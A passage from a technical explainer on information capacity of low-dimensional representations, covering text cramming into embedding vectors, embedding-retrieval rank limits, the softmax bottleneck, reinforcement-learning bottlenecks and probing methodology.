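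Accuracy was measured with teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token from the vector and the correct earlier tokens, even if it got some of those wrong. At a threshold of 99% accuracy, one vector could hold 1,568 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, 512 for Llama-3.2-1B and 80 for Pythia-160M. Fan fiction published after October 2024 gave the same three lengths as old books, so the models were not simply reciting memorised text. For random words, the limit for Llama-3.1-8B fell to 792 tokens.

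The drop has a simple explanation. A model can guess much of an ordinary text from the words so far, so the vector has to supply only the rest. Kuratov and colleagues measure that contribution as the information gain,

C = H(text) − H(text | vector),

where H is the model's total surprise in bits, the sum of −log₂ p over the correct tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was 4,866 bits on books and 4,541 on random words, which is nearly the same although the random texts were half as long. The vector's limit is therefore better expressed in bits than in tokens. If a text's surprise without the vector is below the model's limit, the model can reproduce it.

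The measured gain is 7% of what the vector could store. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, enough for 3,862 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 even if no token were predictable. Width does not determine the limit, since models with about a billion parameters and equally wide embeddings had limits from 128 to 512 tokens. The number of tokens that can be reproduced grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector.

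### From 99% accuracy to perfect reconstruction

In free generation, a model's input includes the tokens it has already produced instead of the correct text. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) reports that many vectors with 99% accuracy under teacher forcing fail in free generation. The remaining errors are mostly in the first two tokens, and after a wrong start the model continues with a different text. In one set of runs with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 99.7% with teacher forcing and 1.3% in free generation. In another, it was 99.96% with teacher forcing and 40% in free generation. The standard deviation of the 40% figure was 49 percentage points, which suggests that a text usually came out either nearly complete or almost entirely wrong.

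Their own method stores the text one token at a time. It optimises the vector until the model reproduces the first token, then adds the second and continues from the same vector. It stops when it cannot reach perfect reconstruction within 1,000 optimisation steps for a new token or 10,000 steps overall. More surprising tokens tended to need more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

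With this method, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce an average of 1,438 tokens from one vector in free generation. The information gain was 4,391 bits, or 1.07 bits per dimension. A noisy coordinate could carry that much at a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.4, although here no noise was added and each coordinate was stored with far more precision.

One bit per dimension is not a general law. For SmolLM2-1.7B, Tarasov and colleagues measured 1,208 bits with the standard method and 3,271 bits when they optimised the vector through a different set of variables. The vector had the same number of dimensions both times, so the lower figure must reflect the limits of the optimiser rather than the vector's capacity. All such measurements are lower bounds on how many bits a vector of that size can hold.

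The alternative description is easy to misread. It writes the vector as

e = Wz + b,

where z has 256 numbers, and the results carry the label "dim=256". With Llama-3.1-8B it reached 1,697 tokens, which might suggest that 256 numbers can hold a text of that length. But the method fits W and b separately for every text, and W alone has 4,096 × 256, or about a million, entries.

In a further experiment with SmolLM2-1.7B, Tarasov and colleagues trained one shared W and b together with a separate set of 256 numbers for each of 50 texts. Each text could still be 742 tokens long on average. They then froze W and b and fitted only the 256 numbers for each of 50 new texts, and the average fell to 8.7 tokens and 36 bits. Todorov and Sabatelli's encoder can learn to suit its fixed projection, but in this test neither the projection nor the model could adapt.

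Principal component analysis also makes the stored text look simpler than it is. As the text grows, the vector moves along a path through the space. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 83 directions account for 99% of the variance along that path, but near-perfect reconstruction requires substantially more. Some of the text therefore depends on directions that share the remaining 1% of the variance, as the position of the robot's door did.

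### A stored text can disrupt other tasks

If the vector encoded the text as the model normally represents it, the model should be able to use it for other tasks. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most sensible of four continuations. They stored the start of each item in a vector, placed the vector before that same text, which the model could still read, and had Llama-3.1-8B choose. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%. On the easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions, it fell from 63.5% to 43.3%. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions that the model had to answer in writing, accuracy dropped to almost zero because the model produced no valid answers. A random vector in the same place did little harm.

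They traced the damage by blocking attention to the vector in selected layers. Blocking it in the first few layers restored the HellaSwag score but destroyed the reconstruction. Blocking it in later layers, where attention to the vector is highest, changed little. The early computations that make the model recite the text also disturb its normal use of the text. The vector acts more like instructions for producing one particular sequence than like a summary.

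One test indicates that a vector also becomes more fragile as it holds more text. For each of ten texts, Tarasov and colleagues tested a 60 × 60 grid of points in the plane through the two main directions of the vector's path. They counted the points at which the model still predicted more than 90% of the tokens correctly. In all four models they tested, the share of such points fell about 100-fold between the start and the end of the path. A region with a hundredth of the area is roughly a tenth as wide in each direction. The grid covers only two directions out of thousands, so it does not replace a test with random noise.

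Many separate vectors can store the same text, including vectors outside the small region. From the same starting vector, different step sizes led to vectors that reconstructed the text equally well but lay about 1.5 times as far from each other as from the start.

### Which documents one vector can retrieve

Cramming uses a decoder with billions of weights and many layers, but much of the practical use of hidden states relies on a far simpler one. Many search systems turn each document into one vector, called an embedding, usually of unit length. They also turn the query into a vector, score each document by the inner product of its vector with the query's, and return the k documents with the highest scores. Each query is therefore a linear readout of the document vectors, which the system computes before it receives any queries.

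In two dimensions, such a readout cannot return every possible pair of documents. Suppose four documents A, B, C and D are evenly spaced around a circle, in that order. The score depends only on the angle between document and query, so the two highest scores always belong to neighbours. No query can return A and C together, or B and D, because they are opposite each other, which leaves only four of the six possible pairs.

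Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit for any number of dimensions. They require that for every set of k documents out of n, some query scores each document in the set at least 2γ above every document outside it. Then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d,

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets and d is the dimension. To see why, take two different sets and the queries that return them. Some document belongs only to the first set and another only to the second. The two queries must rank these documents in opposite orders, each with a gap of at least 2γ, and this forces the queries to lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore do not overlap. They all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

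With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the bound requires at least 12 dimensions to return every pair, 425 to return every set of 100, and 3,296 to return every set of 1,000.

The required gap is essential to this limit. Without it, four dimensions are enough to return any pair from any finite number of documents. Give each document its own angle t and the vector

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t) / √2,

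which has length one. For a pair at angles a and b, the function −(1 − cos(t − a))(1 − cos(t − b)) is zero at a and b and negative everywhere else. Apart from a constant, which does not affect the ranking, it is a weighted sum of the four coordinates, so a query can compute it. The catch is precision, as it was for storing several numbers in the digits of one. With 100 evenly spaced documents, the third-highest score can be within about 0.000005 of the top two.

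Weller and colleagues also optimised the document and query vectors directly, with no text or encoder involved, and needed more than 18 dimensions to return all pairs from 100 documents. Extrapolating from a curve fitted to such results, they estimated a limit of about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. They treat these limits as the best any embedding model could do. But four dimensions are enough to return all pairs, so the estimates reflect the limits of their training method rather than those of the geometry.

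### What the LIMIT benchmark shows

To test real embedding models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Its 50,000 documents list things that fictional people like, and its 1,000 queries ask who likes a certain thing. Each query has exactly two correct answers, drawn from a group of only 46 people, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs in that group.

The best embedding models had trouble finding even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. BM25, an older method that matches words, came close to a perfect score. But on the version with only the 46 relevant people, replacing the items with synonyms cut BM25's score by 89%.

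The number of dimensions cannot be the whole explanation, because free optimisation solved the 46-document version with only 12, while the tested models have between 1,024 and 4,096. Training one model on similar examples raised the share of correct documents it ranked in its top ten to only 2.8%, but training it on the test queries worked. Its vectors can therefore represent the answers, and the difficulty is learning an encoder that produces such vectors for new items. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work closed much of the gap on LIMIT through fine-tuning.

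### A limit that remains with exact numbers

Agarwal and colleagues use an argument that does not depend on a gap between scores. Write the scores of all queries and documents as a matrix G, with one row per query. Each entry is the inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, so G has rank at most d. In each row, subtract a threshold that separates the relevant documents from the others. This adds at most one to the rank and leaves a matrix that is positive for relevant documents and negative for irrelevant ones. The lowest rank of any matrix with that pattern of signs is called the sign-rank. Hence

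d ≥ sign-rank − 1.

For all pairs of documents, the sign-rank is at most five, because the four-dimensional arrangement works. Other patterns have a much higher sign-rank. Agarwal and colleagues consider queries like "black or brown, and cotton or linen", but with m requirements and 4m² ways to meet each one. They build a family of these queries for which a single vector's dimension must grow exponentially with m, even with unlimited precision.

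Using several vectors per document avoids this growth. The system matches each query vector to the document vector that gives the highest score, then averages these scores. Taking the maximum handles "or", since one good match is enough. Averaging handles "and", since the average reaches its highest value only if every requirement has a match. For the same family of queries, the total size of this representation grows only as m⁶, but the constants are so large that the construction uses vectors with 772 million dimensions for m = 2. The proof concerns growth rates and has little bearing on the sizes that search engines use.

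For a practical comparison, Agarwal and colleagues created ANDOR, a set of 50,000 product descriptions with shopping queries of this form. One of the models they tested, Jina Embeddings v4, can produce either one vector or many. After joint fine-tuning of both outputs, the version with many vectors found 62% more of the relevant products in its top 100, and 105% more in its top two. Both versions share the same underlying network, so this test is fairer than comparing unrelated models. But the version with many vectors stores 128 numbers per token, while the other stores 2,048 for the whole document, so the first uses more storage for any description longer than 16 tokens. ANDOR's queries also differ from the family used in the proof, so these results cannot confirm the exponential gap.

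### Why a language model's scores have limited rank

The final readout of a language model has the same structure, with contexts in place of queries and tokens in place of documents. Collect the final hidden states for C contexts in a matrix H with C rows and d columns. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the unembedding matrix U has V rows and d columns, and the logits are

L = HUᵀ.

Each row of L is a weighted sum of the d rows of Uᵀ, so L has rank at most d, however many contexts and tokens there are. To get log-probabilities, the model subtracts the logarithm of the sum of a row's exponentiated logits from every entry in that row, which can raise the rank to at most d + 1. If the true log-probabilities of a language have a higher rank, the model cannot match them exactly. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck, after the function that converts logits into probabilities.

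Llama-3.1-8B computes 128,256 logits from 4,096 numbers, so the logits satisfy at least 124,160 independent linear equations in every context. Suppose the row for "queen" equals the row for "king" minus the row for "man" plus the row for "woman". If "king" and "woman" each have a logit of 5 in some context and "man" has a logit of 0, the logit for "queen" must be 10. The model therefore cannot make "king" and "woman" the two most likely words in that context, just as no query on the circle could return A and C.

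The constraint is much weaker for the single most likely token. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proved that two dimensions are enough to give that token the correct probability to any desired accuracy, for a vocabulary of any size. If the rows of U are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, a state that points towards a token's row gives that token the highest logit. But with 128,256 tokens, the state would need a length of about 830 million to put that logit one unit above its neighbours'. A wide state can separate its tokens without such extreme values.

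### The dispute over lost training signal

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer also slows down learning. During training, the loss produces a gradient g with one number per token, equal to the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct token and minus 0 for the rest. The hidden state receives only

Uᵀg,

which has d numbers. The part of g that is perpendicular to all the columns of U becomes zero and never reaches the earlier layers. In five families of language models, the length of that part was 95% to 99% of the length of g.

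The part of the gradient that gets through has between 14% and 31% of the original length, not 1% to 5%. It is perpendicular to the part that is lost, so their squared lengths add up, not their lengths. This range agrees with the cosine similarities of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi report. A random gradient over 128,256 tokens would keep about 18% of its length when projected onto 4,096 dimensions.

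One experiment measured the effect on training by comparing eight models of about 2 billion parameters that had the same layers but different output heads. In each model, the output matrix U was the product of two thinner matrices, which limited its rank to a value between 32 and 4,096. The model with rank 4,096 needed a sixteenth of the training data to reach the final loss of the model with rank 32. In a second experiment, each training sequence repeated one symbol, and models failed to learn this trivial rule when the vocabulary was large.

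Lowering the rank, however, changes both the gradient passed back to the earlier layers and the predictions the model can make. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, August 2026) reports an experiment that separates these effects. In one condition, the model keeps its full output head and updates it normally, and only the gradient passed to the earlier layers has a reduced rank. In the other, the head itself has the reduced rank. The table gives the average increase in loss over normal training, from five runs per condition.

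| Model | Rank kept | Only the gradient restricted | Whole head restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level, width 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Byte-level, width 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Byte-level, width 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| Subword, width 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

At half rank in the larger model, restricting only the gradient did about a third as much damage as restricting the whole head, so most of the harm from a low-rank head need not come from lost training signal. But at rank 4 in the smaller model, restricting only the gradient did more than two thirds as much damage as restricting the whole head. The strongest restriction in Godey and Artzi's runs was even more severe, keeping 32 of 4,096 dimensions, so the gradient may have played a larger role there.

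Murugan also disputes the word "lost", because the part of g that does not reach the hidden state h still trains the output matrix. The gradient for that matrix is ghᵀ, which includes this part of g. When Murugan removed it from the updates to the output matrix, the loss of the byte-level model rose by 0.625, more than in any condition in the table.

The repeated-symbol experiment is also flawed because, at the largest vocabulary, each symbol appeared about 300 times but in only about five separate sequences. In a simplified version with the same number of training positions, a model reached 100% accuracy when every position came from a separate draw, and 26.6% when each draw filled 64 positions. Murugan also added thousands of output classes that were never correct. This made the vocabulary 16 times larger without changing the text, and the loss barely changed.

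These tests used models with at most 2.26 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Godey and Artzi's. They also removed directions that normally reach the hidden state, so they cannot show whether additional signal would help. Murugan tried several extra routes for the missing part of the gradient, and none improved on well-tuned standard training. The projection of the gradient is a mathematical fact, but so far no experiment shows that it harms a model whose output head has full rank.

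### Why a vector can hold more than a linear readout can express

The same vectors can have a large capacity with one decoder and strict limits with another. Suppose the robot's two-number bottleneck takes ten different states, with no three on a line. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign a left or right turn to each state. A decoder that recognises every state individually can produce all of these assignments. A linear readout has to separate the left-turn states from the right-turn states with a straight line, which is possible for only 92 of the assignments.

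In the cramming experiments, the whole language model serves as the decoder. Tarasov and colleagues varied its depth by keeping only the first layers and briefly retraining the model. With Qwen3-8B, one vector held 119 tokens when a single layer remained, 625 with eight layers and 774 with all 36. The number of coordinates in the vector stayed the same, so the increase came from the deeper decoder. More depth does not always help, as one vector held more tokens with eight layers of SmolLM2-1.7B than with all 24.

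Retrieval shows the same contrast. On the 46-document version of LIMIT, the best embedding models placed fewer than 60% of the correct documents in their top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that received all the documents and queries together, answered all 1,000 queries correctly. It has a more powerful decoder, and it doesn't have to compress each document before receiving the query.

The linear limit is harmless for a robot that makes only one decision, because its encoder can learn to place the states on the correct sides of a line. Each further decision read from the same two numbers needs its own line dividing the same ten points, and lines can produce at most 92 of the 1,024 possible decisions, however the points are arranged.

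## Measuring how much task information survives a few coordinates

Capacity and rank limits don't determine how many coordinates a particular network needs for a particular task. One way to measure this is to train the network with a bottleneck of width k, then retrain it with smaller values of k until performance drops. Another is to project a trained network's hidden state onto k directions and train a probe on the resulting k numbers.

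For the robot, the built-in design means training a new network for each k. If the robot still finds the door, k numbers are enough for the task. This result doesn't show that a robot trained without the bottleneck relies on only k numbers, since the narrow network may have learned a different encoding.

Adding a projection after training makes it possible to examine the encoding that the original network learned. Suppose the door is equally likely to be on either side, and a probe that reads 8 of the 512 directions identifies the correct side in 90% of trials. By Fano's inequality, those 8 numbers carry at least 1 − H_b(0.1) = 0.53 bits about the door's location. A failed probe would not set an upper limit on that information, because the probe might be too weak to extract it. The experiment also doesn't feed the 8 numbers to the robot, so it doesn't test whether they affect the robot's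 behaviour.

A score for 8 chosen directions also means little without a comparison to 8 random ones. Suppose the state varies equally in all d directions and the target is a weighted sum of the coordinates, y = w · h. A linear probe on a k-dimensional subspace can then explain a fraction of the target's variance equal to the share of w's squared length that lies inside the subspace. For a random subspace this fraction averages k/d, or 1.6% for 8 directions out of 512. Real states vary far more along some directions than others, which changes this average. If all the states lay in a five-dimensional subspace, almost any 8 random directions would identify each state completely. Researchers therefore have to measure the random score, and only the gap between the two scores shows that the choice of directions matters.

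### Fixed bottlenecks in reinforcement learning

Todorov and Sabatelli used the built-in design, with the fixed projection B between the encoder and the heads. Their theoretical result concerns the value function V(s), which is the total future reward that the best possible agent can expect from situation s, with later rewards counting for less. They assume that the encoder computes features φ(s) from which the value follows linearly:

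V(s) = Θφ(s).

If the matrix Θ has rank r, a bottleneck with k ≥ r can still represent the value function exactly.

To see why, let the encoder's last layer compute the hidden state h = Wφ(s), so that the bottleneck receives z = Bᵀh. Any matrix of rank r is a product of two thinner matrices, Θ = LR, where R has r rows. If k is larger than r, add rows of zeros to R and columns of zeros to L. Now set W = BR. The columns of B are orthonormal, so BᵀB is the identity matrix and

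z = BᵀBRφ(s) = Rφ(s).

A head that multiplies z by L then outputs LRφ(s), which is the exact value.

This works for every orthonormal B because W can move the needed features into whichever k directions B keeps. The second part of the proposition shows that training can use this freedom. Let A = BᵀW be the combined map from features to bottleneck. A step of gradient descent with step size η changes A by −η BᵀB G, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to A. Since BᵀB is the identity, this is the same update as for an ordinary trainable layer with k rows. Training a layer followed by a fixed random projection is therefore no harder than training an ordinary narrow layer. This does not hold for a projection added after training, because the encoder can no longer adapt to it.

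Each configuration ran ten times, with settings chosen for an agent without a bottleneck. On two classic control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, an agent with a bottleneck of two numbers (k = 2) matched the agent without one, while k = 1 did clearly worse or failed. In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, one to three numbers were enough. When Todorov and Sabatelli allowed three numbers on the two-link arm task, the bottleneck states stayed close to a two-dimensional surface, and the small variation away from it had little relation to the agent's value estimates.

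Larger tasks needed more. The table gives, for each task, a width that was too small and one that was enough.

| Task | Encoder width | Too small | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk (Atari) | 512 | 1 | 2 |
| Battle Zone (Atari) | 512 | 4 | 8 |
| Name This Game (Atari) | 512 | 8 | 64 |
| Phoenix and Q*bert (Atari) | 512 | 8 | 128 |
| Reacher (simulated arm) | 256 | 2 | 6 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated runner) | 256 | 4 | 14 |
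| Pusher (simulated arm) | 256 | 2 | 16 |
| Humanoid (simulated walker) | 256 | 6 | 18 |

In the physics simulations, 18 numbers or fewer could replace 256. The reduction was smaller in Phoenix and Q*bert, where 128 numbers, a quarter of the encoder's width, were enough. "Enough" means that the ten runs showed no clear difference from the agent without a bottleneck. In some tasks the scores levelled off near the lower end of that agent's confidence interval, so a small loss remains possible.

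### What the threshold measures

The proposition explains only part of the table. If an agent estimates a single value for each situation, Θ has only one row, so its rank is at most 1 and one number is enough to represent the value. The agents in the four physics simulations work this way, yet two numbers were too few for Reacher and six were too few for Humanoid. This is probably because the head that chooses the actions reads the same k numbers and has to control several joints at once, which the proposition does not cover. In classic control, the agents estimate a separate value for each action, so the rank can be as high as the number of actions. The cart has two actions, which is consistent with its threshold of two.

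The linear assumption is also hard to test, because a sufficiently powerful encoder could compute the value itself as one of its features, which would make the assumption true for any task. Todorov and Sabatelli see the low thresholds as indirect support for the assumption but accept that other explanations are possible. The sweep directly measures how many coordinates this training method needs to succeed.

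Layer normalisation also complicates the Atari results, because those agents apply it after the projection. The standard version subtracts the mean of the k numbers and divides by their standard deviation. With k = 1 the result is always zero, so the agent receives no information about the game. With k = 2 the two numbers become 1 and −1, in one order or the other, unless they are almost equal. The bottleneck therefore passes on little more than one bit, and an agent that always takes its highest-valued action can choose between only two actions. This design explains the failure on Double Dunk at k = 1. The success at k = 2 suggests that an agent can match the baseline on this game with very little information about the screen.

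To test whether orthonormal columns matter, Todorov and Sabatelli replaced B in Humanoid with a matrix of standard normal random numbers, again with k = 8. The feature norms grew rapidly and performance fell. However, the columns of such a matrix with 256 rows are almost perpendicular and have length about 16. BᵀB is then close to 256 times the identity, so in plain gradient descent the replacement mainly increases the step size by a factor of about 256. Dividing the random matrix by 16 would separate the effect of scale from the effect of orthogonality.

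They also varied the encoder's width at k = 8 and found little difference, apart from slightly worse results at 1,024. They conclude that the bottleneck's width matters more than the encoder's. But on this task, a bottleneck of six numbers was too narrow, and the width listed as enough was 18. The bottleneck may already have limited these agents at k = 8, in which case a wider encoder could not have helped.

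Training the projection B did not clearly improve performance. It helped slightly in Humanoid at small k, but in Phoenix at large k performance could collapse completely. As B trained, the states came to use only a small part of the available directions. A fixed B avoided this, which is a practical reason to use one even though it adds no capacity to the network.

### Selected and random directions in a finished network

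*Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (Jang and Ryoo, 2026) compares selected directions with random ones in trained world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. Each model encodes an image as 192 numbers. Training pushes these numbers towards a standard normal distribution, in which every direction has the same variance. Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, so it has little basis for choosing among them.

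They ranked directions by predictability instead. They fitted a linear rule for how one state leads to the next, h′ = Ah + noise. To keep the variance at 1 in every direction, the noise must replace exactly the variance that A removes, so the noise covariance is I − AAᵀ. They then kept the k directions with the least noise. This ranking uses no information about where objects are in the scene, so it does not favour the probe's target in advance.

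They then trained linear probes on 10,000 images to predict positions and angles, and tested the probes on 10,000 images from other episodes. The table gives R², the share of the target's variance that the probe explains.

| Target | 8 selected | 8 random | 32 selected | 32 random | All 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in two rooms | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Joint angles of an arm | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
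| Pusher and T-shaped block | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Cube, one horizontal coordinate | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Cube, height | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.99 |

For most targets, 8 selected directions reveal far more than 8 random ones. The random column is needed to tell whether the arm's 0.98 reflects a good selection or a state in which any 8 directions would do. The gap is nearly gone by 128 directions. For the position in two rooms, the selected directions then reach 0.98 and the random ones reach 0.96.

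If a state varied equally in all 192 directions, 32 random directions would explain about 17% of the variance and 128 would explain 67%. The measured values for random directions are much higher, at 32% and 96%, which suggests that the states vary mainly along far fewer than 192 directions despite the training target.

Directions that are a good general selection can be a poor one for a particular target, such as the cube's height. A linear probe cannot predict the height from even 32 selected directions, but it reaches an R² of 0.24 with 32 random ones. A researcher who looked only at the selected directions might wrongly conclude that the state does not contain the height.

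### Why the number of directions depends on how they are chosen

A task may need fewer dimensions than the 8 or 32 that such a curve suggests, because a linear probe on the full state is itself a projection. If the target is one number, the probe's weights define one direction, and that direction keeps everything the probe can read. For a position with two coordinates, two directions are enough to reach the full score of 0.99. The two most predictable directions reach only 0.47, because the selection rule was designed for something else. The number of directions is therefore an upper limit that depends on the selection rule, and we can learn little about the task from it unless the rule is also reported.

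The same caution applies to a much larger model, Spectator. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained this linear model in *State of Mind* to predict the brain activity of people watching television and films. It takes three minutes of brain scans, summarises them in a state of 2,048 numbers, and updates the state using features of the film. One test, called State, uses films that each person watched twice. The model must predict how brain activity differed between the two viewings, so a model that relies only on the film scores zero.

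Wei and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained linear probes on only the leading principal components of its predicted states. Twelve components recovered half of the full score on both State and Forecast, a second test that measures how well the model predicts the next minute of activity. Forty-eight components recovered 80%, and reaching 90% took 96 components on Forecast and 128 on State. The top 32 components scored 4.0% on State, compared with 1.5% for 32 random directions.

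The full 2,048-dimensional state explains only 5.5% of the variance in the differences between viewings, and these percentages are shares of that 5.5%. Much of the remaining variance may be measurement noise that no model could predict, but the test does not measure how much. The 32 random directions recovered 27% of the full score with only 1.6% as many dimensions, so here too most of the variation must lie in a small part of the space. Principal components work reasonably well here because the directions with large variance happen to be relevant, unlike the robot's wall brightness.

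### Why a probe and a planner can disagree

Jang and Ryoo also tested their directions in planning. Their planner simulates many possible action sequences and chooses the one whose predicted final state is closest to the goal state. It normally measures this distance across all 192 dimensions. For this test, they measured it only in the selected directions and left the encoder, predictor and search method unchanged.

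With plans of ten steps, the success rate rose from 60.0% to 96.7% in the two-room task and from 42.0% to 96.7% in a U-shaped maze. Random subspaces gave no comparable improvement at any width. Removing coordinates cannot add information, but it helps this planner because the planner gives every direction equal weight, so irrelevant directions add error to the distance.

On the arm task, the selected directions brought no such improvement over random ones, even though at k = 8 the probe scored 0.98 on the selected directions and 0.11 on the random ones. This is probably because the planner uses distances rather than coordinates. A random projection from 192 to 32 dimensions shrinks all distances by roughly the same factor, with a typical deviation of about 11%, so the closest plan often remains the closest even though a linear probe could not recover the arm's position from the same 32 numbers.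 Whether a subspace is good enough therefore depends on the readout as well as the task.

Compression failed on some tasks. Pushing the T-shaped block needed the full set of directions, which fits the slow rise of its probe score. All these success rates come from 50 test episodes per task, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

### When the bottleneck and the remainder hold the same information

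Even when k coordinates score high, the other coordinates can still matter. In *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied both parts of a hidden state, using records from 297,915 people learning with an adaptive tutoring program. For each learner, they calculated over time whether recent answers were better or worse than expected and whether practice and study addressed earlier weaknesses.

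Wu and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which updates a hidden state of 320 numbers as it reads a sequence of events, to predict future events and output the two quantities. They compared the full state with the two outputs alone, which they treated as a two-coordinate bottleneck. To obtain the remainder, they used regression to predict each of the 320 numbers from the two outputs, their squares and their product, and subtracted the predictions from the actual values.

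| | Two coordinates | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Macrostructure score | 90.8% | 59.7% |
| Task score | 91.7% | 91.5% |

The percentages are shares of the full state's score. The macrostructure score combines four parts: how accurately a representation gives the two quantities, how well it predicts their next values, the average direction and speed of their movement, and how learners move between six groups. The task score measures how well a simple classifier predicts whether a learner will answer at least half of the next set of questions correctly. Results were similar across six training runs of the network, with average task scores of 93.4% for the two coordinates and 94.4% for the remainder.

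The two task scores add up to 183%, so the two parts cannot hold separate shares of the task information. Much of it must be redundant, present in both. The simplest case is a robot that stores the side of the door twice. Either copy alone contains the full bit, and so do both together. In general, if a and b are two parts of a state,

I(Y; a) + I(Y; b) − I(Y; a, b)

is positive when what the parts share about Y outweighs what only their combination reveals. When two coordinates retain 92% of the task score, it is therefore wrong to infer that the other directions contribute only 8%. Redundancy also affects what noise does to a decision, because a readout can average several noisy copies.

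The subtraction does not completely separate the two parts because it removes only what the regression can predict. The remainder may still depend on the two coordinates in more complicated ways, which may partly explain its macrostructure score of 59.7%. Wu and colleagues therefore call the subtraction a diagnostic, not an intervention on the network.

### How the scoring can inflate retention

The 90.8% figure is also partly due to how Wu and colleagues calculate it. They convert each correlation r to (r + 1)/2, so a correlation of zero gets half the maximum score. When they shuffled each learner's data and counted only the score above the shuffled level, the two coordinates retained 64.7%. For the overall pattern of movement, the real coordinates had a correlation of 0.56 with the data, lower than the 0.71 for the shuffled versions. The bottleneck scored higher than its shuffled versions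 on local direction and most measures of movement between groups, so it does preserve part of the dynamics.

The target is also close to the training objective, because the macrostructure score measures how these two quantities behave and the network was trained to output them. A network trained only to predict future events is a fairer test of whether the quantities arise without direct training. In such networks, the two best linear readings of the hidden state had average correlations of 0.93 and 0.82 with the two quantities, compared with 0.99 and 0.90 in the full model. The information was therefore still present but slightly less accessible.

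Chance performance can also inflate the task score. Suppose guessing is right 50% of the time, and a classifier is right 75% of the time with the full state and 69% with the bottleneck. The bottleneck retains 92% of the accuracy but only 76% of the improvement over guessing.

Even when a score starts at zero, the percentage retained depends on its scale. In the two-room task, 8 selected directions gave an R² of 0.72 for the vertical coordinate, which is 73% of the 0.99 that all 192 gave. But if the coordinate and the state were jointly Gaussian, the information would be ½ log₂(1/(1 − R²)), or about 0.9 bits with 8 directions and 3.3 bits with all of them, so the 8 directions would keep just over a quarter of the information. Both percentages are correct, but a retention percentage is clear only when its scale and zero point are given.

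### Estimating the dimension from mutual information

A linear projection can overstate how many variables a task involves. Suppose an arm can turn through 270 degrees and the hidden state stores the angle as its sine and cosine. The states then lie on three quarters of a circle. Projecting them onto any single direction gives some pairs of angles the same value, so a linear bottleneck needs two numbers to tell all the angles apart. A nonlinear encoder could store the angle as one number.

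Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, try to count the variables directly. For two related sets of observations X and Y, they train one encoder for each and look for the smallest k at which the encoded versions still share all the information:

I(Z_X; Z_Y) ≈ I(X; Y).

They estimate mutual information by training a scoring network, called a critic, to tell matching pairs of X and Y from mismatched ones. The better a critic does this, the more information X and Y must share. They increase k until the estimate stops rising.

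The result depends on the critic. A common critic takes the dot product of the two encodings. With four shared Gaussian variables, it needed five coordinates. The ideal score for Gaussian variables contains a product for each shared variable, plus terms that depend on X alone or Y alone, and the dot product needs an extra coordinate for those terms. The overestimate was much larger when one shared variable came from eight separate clusters. Gulati and colleagues therefore feed both encodings into a small network that can combine them freely. This hybrid critic found the correct number in both cases, even when a fixed nonlinear network had first turned the variables into 500 observed numbers.

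Adding noise lowered the estimated information, but the estimate still stopped rising at the same k. The dimension and the number of bits are therefore separate measurements.

To avoid training a model for every k, Gulati and colleagues train one with 64 coordinates and calculate an effective dimension from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the cross-covariance between the two encodings, which measure how strongly the encodings vary together along each pair of directions:

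d_eff = (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ².

Four equal nonzero values give exactly 4. Values of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 give 2.65, even though four directions carry some signal. The method performed well in Gaussian tests that divided the information equally between the variables, but a real hidden state may not divide it equally. About 1,000 examples were enough for the two main test cases, but the estimates failed when the dataset was too small for the number of variables or when each variable carried too little information.

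A sufficiently powerful critic could decode several variables from a single number that interleaves their digits, so the smallest k would always be 1. The method gives sensible answers because the encoders and critics are small networks that do not learn such encodings in practice. It measures how many coordinates a reasonably smooth readout needs, which is usually the more useful quantity but depends on the readout as well as the information.

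### Probe capacity

Every probe involves the same choice between a simple and a flexible readout. Wu and colleagues compared linear probes with a more flexible method on the same inputs. The flexible probe raised the correlations with the two quantities by only 0.015 and 0.004 in the full model, but by 0.062 and 0.073 in a network trained only to predict correct answers. Linear probes alone would therefore understate how much information the second network contains.

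As k grows, a probe has more weights and can memorise more of its training examples. A linear probe can fit any labels, even random ones, if it has at least as many independent inputs as examples. A fair curve therefore uses data that the probe has not seen, and a comparison with shuffled labels shows how much of a score comes from memorisation. It also helps to compare against a probe on the same number of random directions, because it has as many weights as the probe on the selected directions.

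### From readable to used information

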